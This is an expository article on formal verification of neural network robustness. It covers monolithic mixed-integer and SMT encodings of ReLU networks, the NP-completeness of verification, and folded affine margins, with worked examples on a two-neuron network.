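# Certifying neural network robustness by symbolic propagation, and checking the full formulation against a folded one

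## Networks, perturbations and certificates

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Small changes to the input, even ones too slight for a person to notice, can change the answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one input and one stated set of changes, no adversarial example exists. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs.

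Interest in proofs grew out of a series of failed defences. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, describe how a defence would stop every known attack until someone invented a stronger one that defeated it. They wanted a bound that holds against all attacks within a class, including unknown ones. Around the same time, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for instance that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

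Robustness is the property that verifiers check most often. One reason, according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does so correctly. Robustness avoids this problem because it requires only that the network's answer stay the same when the picture changes a little. However, a certificate of robustness is no evidence that the answer is right, since a network can give the same wrong answer before and after the change.

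### What a feed-forward network computes

A feed-forward network alternates two kinds of step. The first is an affine map, which computes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and adds a constant to each. For a layer with input vector z, this is v = Wz + b, where W contains the fixed weights and b the constants. The second applies an activation function to each coordinate of v separately and passes the results to the next layer. A neuron is one coordinate of v together with its activation.

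The two most important activation functions here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and LeakyReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). LeakyReLU also leaves non-negative numbers unchanged but multiplies negative ones by a fixed factor α, usually small. Each function consists of two linear pieces, called branches, that meet at zero. The branch constraint is the inequality that determines which branch applies, v ≥ 0 for the identity branch and v < 0 for the other. At v = 0, both branches give the correct value.

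A composition of affine maps is affine, so without activations a network of any depth would reduce to a single affine map, and checking its robustness would take only basic arithmetic. A ReLU network reduces in the same way once the branch of every neuron is known. Verification is hard because a perturbation can switch neurons from one branch to the other, and n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

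In practice, far fewer neurons have an undetermined branch. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) studies classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of its networks, trained to be robust, has 4,804 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, bounds on the neurons' inputs were enough to prove which branch nearly all of them take. On average, about 121 remained unstable, meaning that the bounds did not determine their branch.

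ReLUs can switch branches without changing how the output depends on the input. Katz and colleagues use a network with one input and two hidden ReLUs as an example. Both ReLUs switch branches as the input passes through zero, but the output always equals the input.

### Two neurons, worked by hand

A slightly richer network is still small enough for pencil and paper. It has two inputs and two classes, with scores

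s₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  s₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For the input (1, 0.5), the affine step gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the first neuron and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. Both numbers are positive, so both neurons are on the identity side of ReLU and the scores are also 1.5 and 0.5. The network therefore predicts the first class.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competitor, here 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The decision holds while the margin is positive. With more than two classes, each competitor has its own margin, and all of them must stay positive. This network ends in ReLUs, while most end in an affine layer, but the difference is harmless. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) follows the common practice of appending an extra affine layer that computes the margins and treating them as the network's output.

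The perturbation set is the collection of all changes to the input that the proof has to cover. Usually each coordinate may move by at most ε, independently of the others. In the example, x₁ ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and x₂ from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε, which makes a square around the nominal input. With more coordinates the square becomes a box, known as an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The table traces four inputs through the network.

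| Input (x₁, x₂) | Largest change | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (1.3, 0.2) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 and 1.1 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | −0.2 |

At (0.7, 0.8) the second neuron has crossed to its zero side, so any correct bounds for ε = 0.3 must leave it unstable. The margin there is nevertheless larger than before. At (1, −0.1) the margin is negative and the second class wins. This input is a counterexample, which is a member of the perturbation set at which the property fails, and it refutes robustness for every ε of 0.6 or more. The table cannot settle whether the network is robust for ε = 0.3, because its two favourable points are only two of the infinitely many in the square.

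A certified radius is a perturbation size up to which the network's decision provably does not change. It is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that does change the decision, and the bound can be loose. Tjeng and colleagues computed that smallest perturbation exactly for small MNIST networks and compared it with the radii that faster, approximate methods could certify. The best certified radius was less than half the true value, so a network that withstands perturbations up to 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05.

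The perturbation can also act on a vector inside the network instead of the input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) perturbs the last internal vector of a language model before the final scores. In either case, the proof covers only the points inside the box. A rotated image, or one with a sticker in the corner, may lie far outside a box of radius 0.1 and still look unchanged to a person. Tjeng and colleagues left open how to define perturbation sets that match what people see as similar.

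### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

The obvious way to check robustness is to attack the network, which means searching for a counterexample. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the perturbation set and moves step by step in the direction that shrinks the margin, staying inside the set. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that set, but a failed one shows only that the margin is positive at the points it visited. Li, Song and Li (2026) therefore conclude in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that a verifier cannot treat a region as safe just because it survived an attack.

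For one MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the error measured with PGD was 39.22%. Tjeng and colleagues then found either a proof or a counterexample for every test image, which put the true error at 48.98%. PGD, a strong attack, had missed existing counterexamples for nearly one image in ten. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.1, the two figures were much closer, at 4.11% and 4.38%. But nobody can tell from the attack alone whether its figure is close to the true error.

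In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks to defeat attacks. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside the perturbation set while classifying almost everything around those points correctly. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that survived. Because the cases were hand-made and selected this way, they give no estimate of how often attacks fail on ordinary networks. They do show that a very thorough search can find no counterexample even when one is known to exist. In the two networks where the team measured it, the pockets of error were tiny, with the planted points lying on average less than a thousandth from correctly classified inputs.

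### The question turned round

Robustness is a claim about every point of the perturbation set. Verifiers usually work with its negation, which is a claim about one point: is there a perturbation in the set that makes the margin zero or less? For the two-neuron network the query is to find x₁ and x₂ with

|x₁ − 1| ≤ ε,  |x₂ − 0.5| ≤ ε  and  ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.

If such numbers exist, the query is satisfiable and the numbers are a counterexample. If none exist, the query is unsatisfiable, and that result is the certificate, because a statement holds in all cases exactly when its negation holds in none. This confuses newcomers because the desired result is a negative answer.

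It is now standard for a query to describe a counterexample to the property being verified. VNN-LIB is the common language for verifier queries. For the language's first version, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample query that lists bounds on the inputs and then asserts that one output is no larger than another. In the field's annual competition, each specification also defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). With several classes, the query joins the conditions for the competing classes with "or", so a counterexample is a point where the output for at least one of them equals or exceeds the output for the class being certified.

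Counting a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as a failure, as above, is the cautious choice. Tjeng and colleagues instead search for a competing class with a strictly higher score, so ties pass. Strict inequalities are also awkward for some proof methods. A small example in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) avoids them. To check that an output never exceeds 1, it searches for outputs of at least 1.1, so a failed search proves only that the output stays below 1.1.

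A counterexample is easier to check than an answer of "unsatisfiable". Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it once, but "unsatisfiable" covers infinitely many inputs, and no single run can confirm it. When two tools disagree, the competition's rules therefore place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because it can produce the offending input for the organisers to run. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

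A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness requires much more computation because of the 2ⁿ branch combinations, and with a time limit even a complete verifier leaves some queries open. Incomplete verifiers save time by reasoning about a larger, simpler set of outputs that contains all the real ones. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, the certificate is valid. If not, the output that violates the property may be one the network can never produce, so the verifier has to report "unknown". Randomized smoothing is a statistical alternative that certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier, with a small, fixed chance of error. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*,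 class it as probabilistic verification.

### Keeping symbols or substituting them away

Symbolic propagation represents the network inside the proof by passing expressions in the perturbation through the layers, where a cruder method would pass a separate numerical range for each neuron. The symbolic approach can use a monolithic formulation or a folded computation. A monolithic formulation keeps a variable for every intermediate value and a constraint for every branch, and passes the whole system to a solver. This is general, but the system grows with the network. A folded computation substitutes the intermediate values away until only numbers or one affine function of the perturbation remain. The result is compact, but computing it requires knowing which branch each neuron takes. Somani built both for the same circuit, extracted from a model the size of GPT-2, and could therefore compare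 their answers.

### What could be wrong with a certificate

A verifier reports "unsatisfiable" when it concludes that no counterexample exists. That conclusion can be wrong if the method is unsound or if the program that implements it contains mistakes. A theorem can prove the method sound, but mistakes in the program have to be exposed by tests with known answers. Zhou and colleagues ran well-established verifiers on problems with planted counterexamples, where "certified" is always the wrong answer, and three of the verifiers returned it anyway.

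Agreement tests can catch errors in translating the network into constraints. If two formulations of the same network give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the tests will miss a mistake that both share. Worked cases show that such proofs exist for more than toy problems. Someone who distrusts the solver on a particular query can ask for a checked proof, in which the solver records each step and a separate, simpler program checks them.

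It can also be unclear which network a certificate covers. Verifiers often treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds at almost every step. Roy and colleagues point out that the first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to state which kind of number they meant.

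## Keeping every variable: the network as one constraint system

The monolithic formulation keeps every intermediate value as a variable. Let d be the perturbation, x the perturbed input, z the value entering an activation function (v in the earlier formula) and h the value leaving it. The table below gives the whole system for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.45.

| Part of the system | Constraints |
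|---|---|
| Perturbation set | −0.45 ≤ d₁ ≤ 0.45 and −0.45 ≤ d₂ ≤ 0.45 |
| Perturbed input | x₁ = 1 + d₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + d₂ |
| Affine layer | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ |
| First ReLU | either z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁, or z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0 |
| Second ReLU | either z₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = z₂, or z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0 |
| Negated property | h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0 |

A deeper network repeats the affine and ReLU rows for each layer, with the h of one layer feeding the z of the next. LeakyReLU changes only the second alternative, replacing h = 0 with h = αz.

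The formulation is exact because the perturbation d determines every other variable. Its values determine x, x determines z, and z determines h, layer after layer. Each solution therefore records one complete run of the network on an input in the perturbation set, with a margin of zero or less, and every such run is a solution. If the system has no solution, the network has no counterexample. This holds over the real numbers, which Albarghouthi also uses to define a network.

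### Settling the example by cases

Every row in the table is linear except the two "either/or" rows, and linear systems are easy to solve. Since x₁ lies between 0.55 and 1.45 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.95, z₁ lies between 0.6 and 2.4. The first neuron must therefore be on its identity side, which reduces its "either/or" row to h₁ = z₁. But z₂ lies between −0.4 and 1.4, so the second neuron is unstable and leaves two cases to check.

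If the second neuron is on its identity side, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If it is on its zero side, the margin is z₁, which is at least 0.6. Neither case allows a margin of zero or less, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network is robust for ε = 0.45. The square for ε = 0.3 lies inside the square for ε = 0.45, so the same certificate also proves robustness for ε = 0.3, which a handful of sampled points could not prove.

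At ε = 0.55 the first neuron is still stable, but x₂ can fall to −0.05 and the margin 2x₂ to −0.1. One counterexample is (1, −0.05), where the scores are 0.95 and 1.05. The decision first fails at ε = 0.5, where x₂ reaches zero and the two scores tie. Any method that certifies this network for ε = 0.5 or more is therefore wrong, and one that can certify it only for ε well below 0.5 is loose.

### Replacing "or" with a binary variable

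Some solvers accept the "either/or" rows as they stand. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, write each ReLU in this logical form and pass the system to an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. A mixed-integer solver has no "or". It takes linear inequalities and, for some of the variables, the extra demand that they be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues express the choice of branch with one such variable, a, which is 1 on the identity side and 0 on the zero side. If l and u are known lower and upper bounds on z, the ReLU becomes

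h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  h ≤ ua,  with a equal to 0 or 1.

For the second neuron at ε = 0.45, l = −0.4 and u = 1.4, so the last two inequalities are h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.4(1 − a) and h₂ ≤ 1.4a. Setting a = 0 gives h₂ ≤ 0, which with h₂ ≥ 0 means h₂ = 0. Then h₂ ≥ z₂ gives z₂ ≤ 0, and the remaining inequality gives only the known bound z₂ ≥ −0.4. Setting a = 1 gives h₂ ≤ z₂, which with h₂ ≥ z₂ means h₂ = z₂. Then h₂ ≥ 0 gives z₂ ≥ 0, and h₂ ≤ 1.4 adds nothing. These two cases are the two alternatives of the logical form. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because one linear equation describes it.

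The bounds must hold for every input in the perturbation set. If l were −0.2 here, the system would have no solutions with z₂ below −0.2, and the query would silently omit part of that set. Bounds that are valid but too wide keep the query correct but slow the search. Solvers start by letting the variable a take fractional values, and wide bounds make the resulting linear relaxation admit more values of h that the network cannot produce.

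Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on their MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds and 3% of the images timed out. When they kept separate bounds but computed them over all possible images, not just those within 0.1 of the image being verified, the average was 58 seconds.

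### How solvers search the system

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Trying every combination of ReLU branches soon becomes infeasible, so Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to delay choosing between branches for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from an assignment violating some bounds and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation.

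The worked example for Reluplex has one input, x, between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs receive x and −x, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. Reluplex must determine whether that sum can be at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero and raises the network's output to 0.5 to meet its bound. To make the sum correct, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well. This changes x to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input to −0.5, which is consistent with that ReLU's output of zero. Every constraint now holds, and Reluplex did not have to split the problem into cases by which branch each neuron takes.

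Repairs can also repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into that ReLU's two branches. Splitting also tightens the bounds on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest. They tested several solvers on eight simple queries about the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, with a limit of four hours. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

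These eight queries all had solutions. Proving that a query has no solution can take far longer. Reluplex proved one property on 41 networks, which took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and it ran out of time on four more. The splits were nested only 47 deep on average, even though each network has 300 ReLUs.

Computing better bounds before the search made the mixed-integer approach more competitive than it had looked in that comparison. Tjeng and colleagues first bound each neuron's input with interval arithmetic, the worst-case sums used above for z₁ and z₂. If these bounds don't settle the input's sign, they compute a tighter bound with a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. They stop as soon as the sign is settled, because a better bound on a stable neuron gains nothing. The solver then fixes binary variables one after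 another and solves a linear program at each step of the search. With good bounds, the median number of steps on the network with 4,804 ReLUs was zero. In finding the smallest perturbation that changes a decision, the verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. It also handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching the time limit on 0.31% of the images.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

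Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no amount of preparation removes the worst case. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checked solutions can be translated into it. The usual proof for ReLU networks starts from 3-SAT, the classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three yes/no variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true.

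A small network can evaluate such a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that 1 − x negates x. If a clause has the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when all three are false. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

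The translation has a gap because a network's inputs can be fractions. With every variable at ½, each clause receives a total of 1.5 and outputs 1, so the network accepts even contradictory formulas. Katz and colleagues added a few ReLUs that were meant to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that these ReLUs admit every number from 0 to 1. A later version of the Reluplex work fixed this. Sälzer and Lange's own fix requires ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to equal zero, which is true only at x = 0 and x = 1.

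Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that solutions are quick to check. The original argument was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it. This is quick only if some counterexample has a reasonably short description, which the argument did not establish. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the branch of every neuron. Once the branches are fixed, the whole system is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, and a short counterexample follows from the solution. The theorem therefore holds despite its flawed first proof, and the repaired proof also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the branches. If the number of ReLUs is capped, trying every combination of branches takes polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that with no ReLUs, each query is a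 single linear program.

The problem remains NP-hard under other restrictions, such as limiting the network to one hidden layer and one output, or limiting its weights and biases to three different values. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), simple enumeration scales with the number of inputs essentially as well as any method can.

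*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, exact verification can stay hard without exact coincidences between weights. Even when random noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose largest output is exactly one third of the number of clauses that can be true at once. If the formula is far from satisfiable, this output falls below the value for a satisfiable formula by an amount that grows with the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise grows at the same rate, but at a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, it is almost always too small to change the answer. The result concerns starting networks that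 an adversary picks, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard.

### Unstable neurons drive the cost

For trained networks, measured solving times are the better guide. Tjeng and colleagues recorded these times for five MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1, along with the average number of ReLUs that their bounds left unstable.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Competing classes ruled out early | Mean time (s) |
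|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained against a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, trained against a provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| Two hidden layers of 200, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer of 500, trained against a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

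The first two networks have the same architecture, yet the second took almost 40 times as long. The slowest of the five has only 500 ReLUs, about a hundredth as many as the large convolutional network. These two have similar numbers of unstable neurons, so that number can't fully explain the difference in time. Early bounds on the scores also ruled out most competing classes for the large network, but none of the nine for the slowest. The solver stopped after 1,200 seconds on an image, so the times for the slow cases may be underestimates.

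A larger perturbation set widens every neuron's range, which tends to leave more neurons unstable. Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to certify one input to a collision-avoidance network against changes of up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds against changes of up to 0.1.

### Fewer binary variables

The standard encoding uses one binary variable for each unstable neuron. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) showed in *SART* (sign-absolute reformulation theory) that some of these variables are unnecessary. They start from the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and use the signs of the weights that follow the ReLU to remove those variables.

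In the two-neuron network, the solver minimises the margin h₁ − h₂ and checks whether the minimum is positive. To make the margin small, it lowers h₁ as far as the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁ allow. This limit is the larger of 0 and z₁, which is exactly the ReLU's output, so h₁ needs no binary variable even when its neuron is unstable. But the solver raises h₂, and without a binary variable h₂ would exceed anything the network can produce. At ε = 0.8 both neurons are unstable, and SART needs one binary variable where the standard encoding needs two. At ε = 0.45 only the second neuron is unstable, so both encodings need one.

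Xu and colleagues put the saving in binary variables at 50% in the last hidden layer. That figure counts the minimum and maximum of each output together, since a neuron that needs a binary variable in one problem does not need it in the other. A robustness query requires only the minimum, so its saving depends on how many of the relevant weights are positive. In earlier layers, each unstable neuron keeps its binary variable because the ReLU outputs enter equations rather than the quantity being minimised. Xu and colleagues prove that no exact encoding can do better if P ≠ NP, that is, if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. This holds for networks in general, but particular networks can need far fewer binary variables. If no weight after the first hidden layer is negative, the output is a convex function of the input, and a linear program can find its minimum without any binary variables.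 *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests convex architectures as one way to avoid the hardness results.

Xu and colleagues compared the two encodings on ten small, fully connected networks, with 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. SART reduced timeouts on every network, by one to six images. The average time fell by 1.8% to 23.5% with timeouts included and by 10.0% to 34.4% without them. These gains are modest and may depend on the baseline. As printed, the standard encoding in this comparison uses the single constant M for both bounds, a choice that had badly slowed the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. SART uses M too, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much SART would save with separate bounds.

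To extend the benefit beyond the last layer, Xu and colleagues built a verifier called LayerABS. It works forward through the network, treating each layer in turn as the last, and uses the resulting bounds to stabilise neurons in later layers. Queries that fast linear bounds cannot settle go to a system that encodes only the last two layers exactly, and those still unsettled go to the full system. On their largest network, with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier timed out on 47 of 100 images and LayerABS on 25. Most of that improvement comes from the staging, since LayerABS timed out on only 26 images when Xu and colleagues put the standard encoding back.

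### When the encoder writes down the wrong network

Tjeng and colleagues prove that their inequalities reproduce a ReLU exactly, given correct bounds. No such theorem can show that the system uses the intended network's weights and signs. Suppose an encoder swaps a sign in the two-neuron example and writes z₂ = x₂ − x₁. At ε = 0.55 the smallest margin in the resulting system is 0.4, so even a perfect solver returns "unsatisfiable". This certificate is false because it covers (1, −0.05), where the real network outputs the second class. Comparing the system with the network at the unperturbed input would catch this particular error, because the system's margin there is 1.5 and the network's is 1.

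Such a check misses some errors, including one in the worked example for Reluplex. Katz and colleagues describe a network whose output always equals its input, which requires subtracting the second ReLU's result from the first's. Their printed equations add the two results, so the system encodes the absolute value of the input. The two functions agree on the range from 0 to 1 that the query covers, so the answer is correct and no test inside that range could reveal the difference. The same equations would give wrong answers to queries about negative inputs.

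The encoder can also correctly encode a network that is no longer in use. Developers often delete neurons or round weights to compress a network before installing it on a small device. In an example from Li and Li, a weight of 1.24 becomes 1.2 and one of −2.35 becomes −2.4. The compressed network needs its own constraint system and proof, although parts of the old proof may help find the new one.

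An encoder can be partly checked on problems whose answers are already known. Soltanalian generated 18 random formulas, found the largest number of clauses that can be true at once by trying every assignment, and built the corresponding networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs. A mixed-integer solver then maximised each network's output. The results matched the predictions to within 7.11 × 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of a rounding error. A misplaced sign or a wrong bound would probably have caused a much larger discrepancy, at least on networks of this special design.

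## Substituting variables away: exact folding when the branches are fixed

Once every branch is fixed, substitution eliminates the variables of the monolithic formulation and leaves a single affine function of the perturbation η.

In the two-neuron network, both neurons are on their identity sides at (1, 0.5). As long as they stay there, the scores are

s₁ = 1.5 + η₁ + η₂  and  s₂ = 0.5 + η₁ − η₂,

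and the margin is 1 + 2η₂. The η₁ terms cancel because a change to x₁ moves both scores by the same amount. Tracking a separate range for each score would lose this cancellation. At ε = 0.25, s₁ can fall to 1 and s₂ can rise to 1, so the ranges alone allow a tie, while the folded margin never drops below 0.5.

### Folding layer by layer

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) writes out the substitution for a network of any depth. Let x₀ be the unperturbed input, W⁽ᵏ⁾ and b⁽ᵏ⁾ the weights and constants of layer k, and z⁽ᵏ⁾ the vector of values entering its activations. A diagonal matrix D⁽ᵏ⁾ records each neuron's branch as a diagonal entry, which is 1 for the identity side and 0 for the zero side. For LeakyReLU, α replaces the 0. As long as the branches stay fixed, multiplying z⁽ᵏ⁾ by D⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same as applying the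 activation.

The first layer receives x₀ + η, so z⁽¹⁾ = A⁽¹⁾η + r⁽¹⁾ with A⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾ and r⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x₀ + b⁽¹⁾. Every later layer follows from the one before it:

A⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ᵏ⁾ A⁽ᵏ⁾  and  r⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ᵏ⁾ r⁽ᵏ⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

The vector r⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the network's values at the unperturbed input, and A⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the rates at which they change with η. At the last layer, subtracting the competitor's row from the predicted class's row gives the margin m + c·η, where m is the margin at the unperturbed input and c·η = c₁η₁ + c₂η₂ + ⋯. The folded margin has only one coefficient per coordinate of the perturbation, regardless of the network's depth.

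Each combination of branches has its own affine formula. At (0.7, 0.8), the second neuron is on its zero side, so its diagonal entry is 0, s₂ disappears, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ instead of 2x₂. The inputs that share one combination of branches form a linear region. With the earlier branches fixed, every branch constraint is a linear inequality, so the region is a convex shape with flat sides.

### How far an affine margin can fall

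Suppose that each coordinate of η may change by at most ε. No term cᵢηᵢ can be less than −|cᵢ||ηᵢ|, and |ηᵢ| is at most ε, so

c·η ≥ −ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

The margin reaches this bound when every coordinate moves by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient. The box contains that corner, so the smallest margin is exactly m − ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The margin stays positive exactly when ε is below m/‖c‖₁. With several competitors, the radius is the smallest of these ratios, and a competitor whose coefficients are all zero does not limit it.

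The two-neuron network has m = 1 and c = (0, 2), so its folded margin reaches zero at ε = 0.5. Somani applies the same formula to the GPT-2-sized circuit. The perturbation in that circuit enters after the last activation, so it cannot change any branch and the formula gives the exact radius.

Measuring the perturbation differently changes only the sum. If a norm limits η to ‖η‖ ≤ ε, the margin falls by at most ε times the dual norm of c, which is the largest value of c·η when ‖η‖ ≤ 1. By Hölder's inequality, the dual of ℓₚ is ℓ_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Euclidean length (ℓ₂) is therefore its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞, the largest absolute change, is ℓ₁, the sum of absolute changes. The table applies the formula to the margin and to the neurons' inputs, which are also affine functions of η.

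| Quantity at (1, 0.5) | Value | Coefficients | Reaches zero at (ℓ∞) | (ℓ₂) | (ℓ₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron's input | 1.5 | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Second neuron's input | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Folded margin | 1 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula allows every perturbation in the set, including those that push a pixel below 0 or above 1. The true radius may be larger if pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

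### Two radii

The branch-stability radius is the smallest distance at which any neuron's input reaches zero. No neuron changes branch within this radius. A later neuron's formula depends on the earlier neurons keeping their branches, which can be verified one layer at a time. The first layer's formulas always hold, so its neurons keep their branches within the radius. The second layer's formulas therefore hold there too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

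Croce and colleagues prove that if the folded margin reaches zero before any neuron reaches its threshold, or at the same distance, that point is a real tie between two classes and its distance is the exact robustness radius. They also prove that if a neuron reaches its threshold first, the network is still robust up to the branch-stability radius, but the true radius may be larger. In the running example, a neuron reaches its threshold first, so folding alone proves robustness only up to 0.25, half the true radius of 0.5. With perturbations measured in ℓ₁, both distances are 0.5, and folding gives the exact answer.

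The folded margin also reaches zero at 0.5 in the ℓ∞ case, but it matches the true radius only by coincidence. Beyond 0.25 the formula no longer describes the whole perturbation set. At (0.7, 0.8), for example, it gives a margin of 1.6 instead of the network's 1.5. The error can be much larger. In a one-input network with margin 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.1), the ReLU outputs zero at x = 0, so the folded margin is the constant 1 and its apparent radius is infinite. The real margin reaches zero at x = 0.2. Folding gives a valid certificate only up to the branch-stability radius of 0.1.

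### Why crossing a boundary gives "unknown"

When a neuron crosses its threshold, the margin changes slope but does not jump, because the two pieces of a ReLU meet at zero. On the boundary x₁ = x₂ of the running example, the formulas 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same margin. The decision changes only if the margin reaches zero beyond the boundary. A verifier that uses only one folded formula and finds a branch boundary inside the perturbation set has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it must return "unknown".

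Somani encountered this with a small language model of about 8,000 parameters. The model had two tasks with 128 inputs each and used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear normalisation step. After retraining, exactly half the inputs for each task were within reach of a branch boundary, even at ε = 0.001. The verifier returned "unknown" for both tasks, although Somani found no perturbation that changed a decision. A model retrained without normalisation has no branches after the point where the perturbation enters, and the verifier certified it at every ε tested, up to 0.01. However, that is a different network, so its certificate does not show whether the first one was robust.

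### Sign certificates and the case of exactly zero

If a verifier assigns one neuron to the wrong branch, it folds a different function from the one the network computes. Somani's verifier computes the value entering each LeakyReLU as an exact fraction, so rounding cannot flip the sign of a number close to zero. It then records the sign as a sign certificate, which anyone can check by recomputing the fraction.

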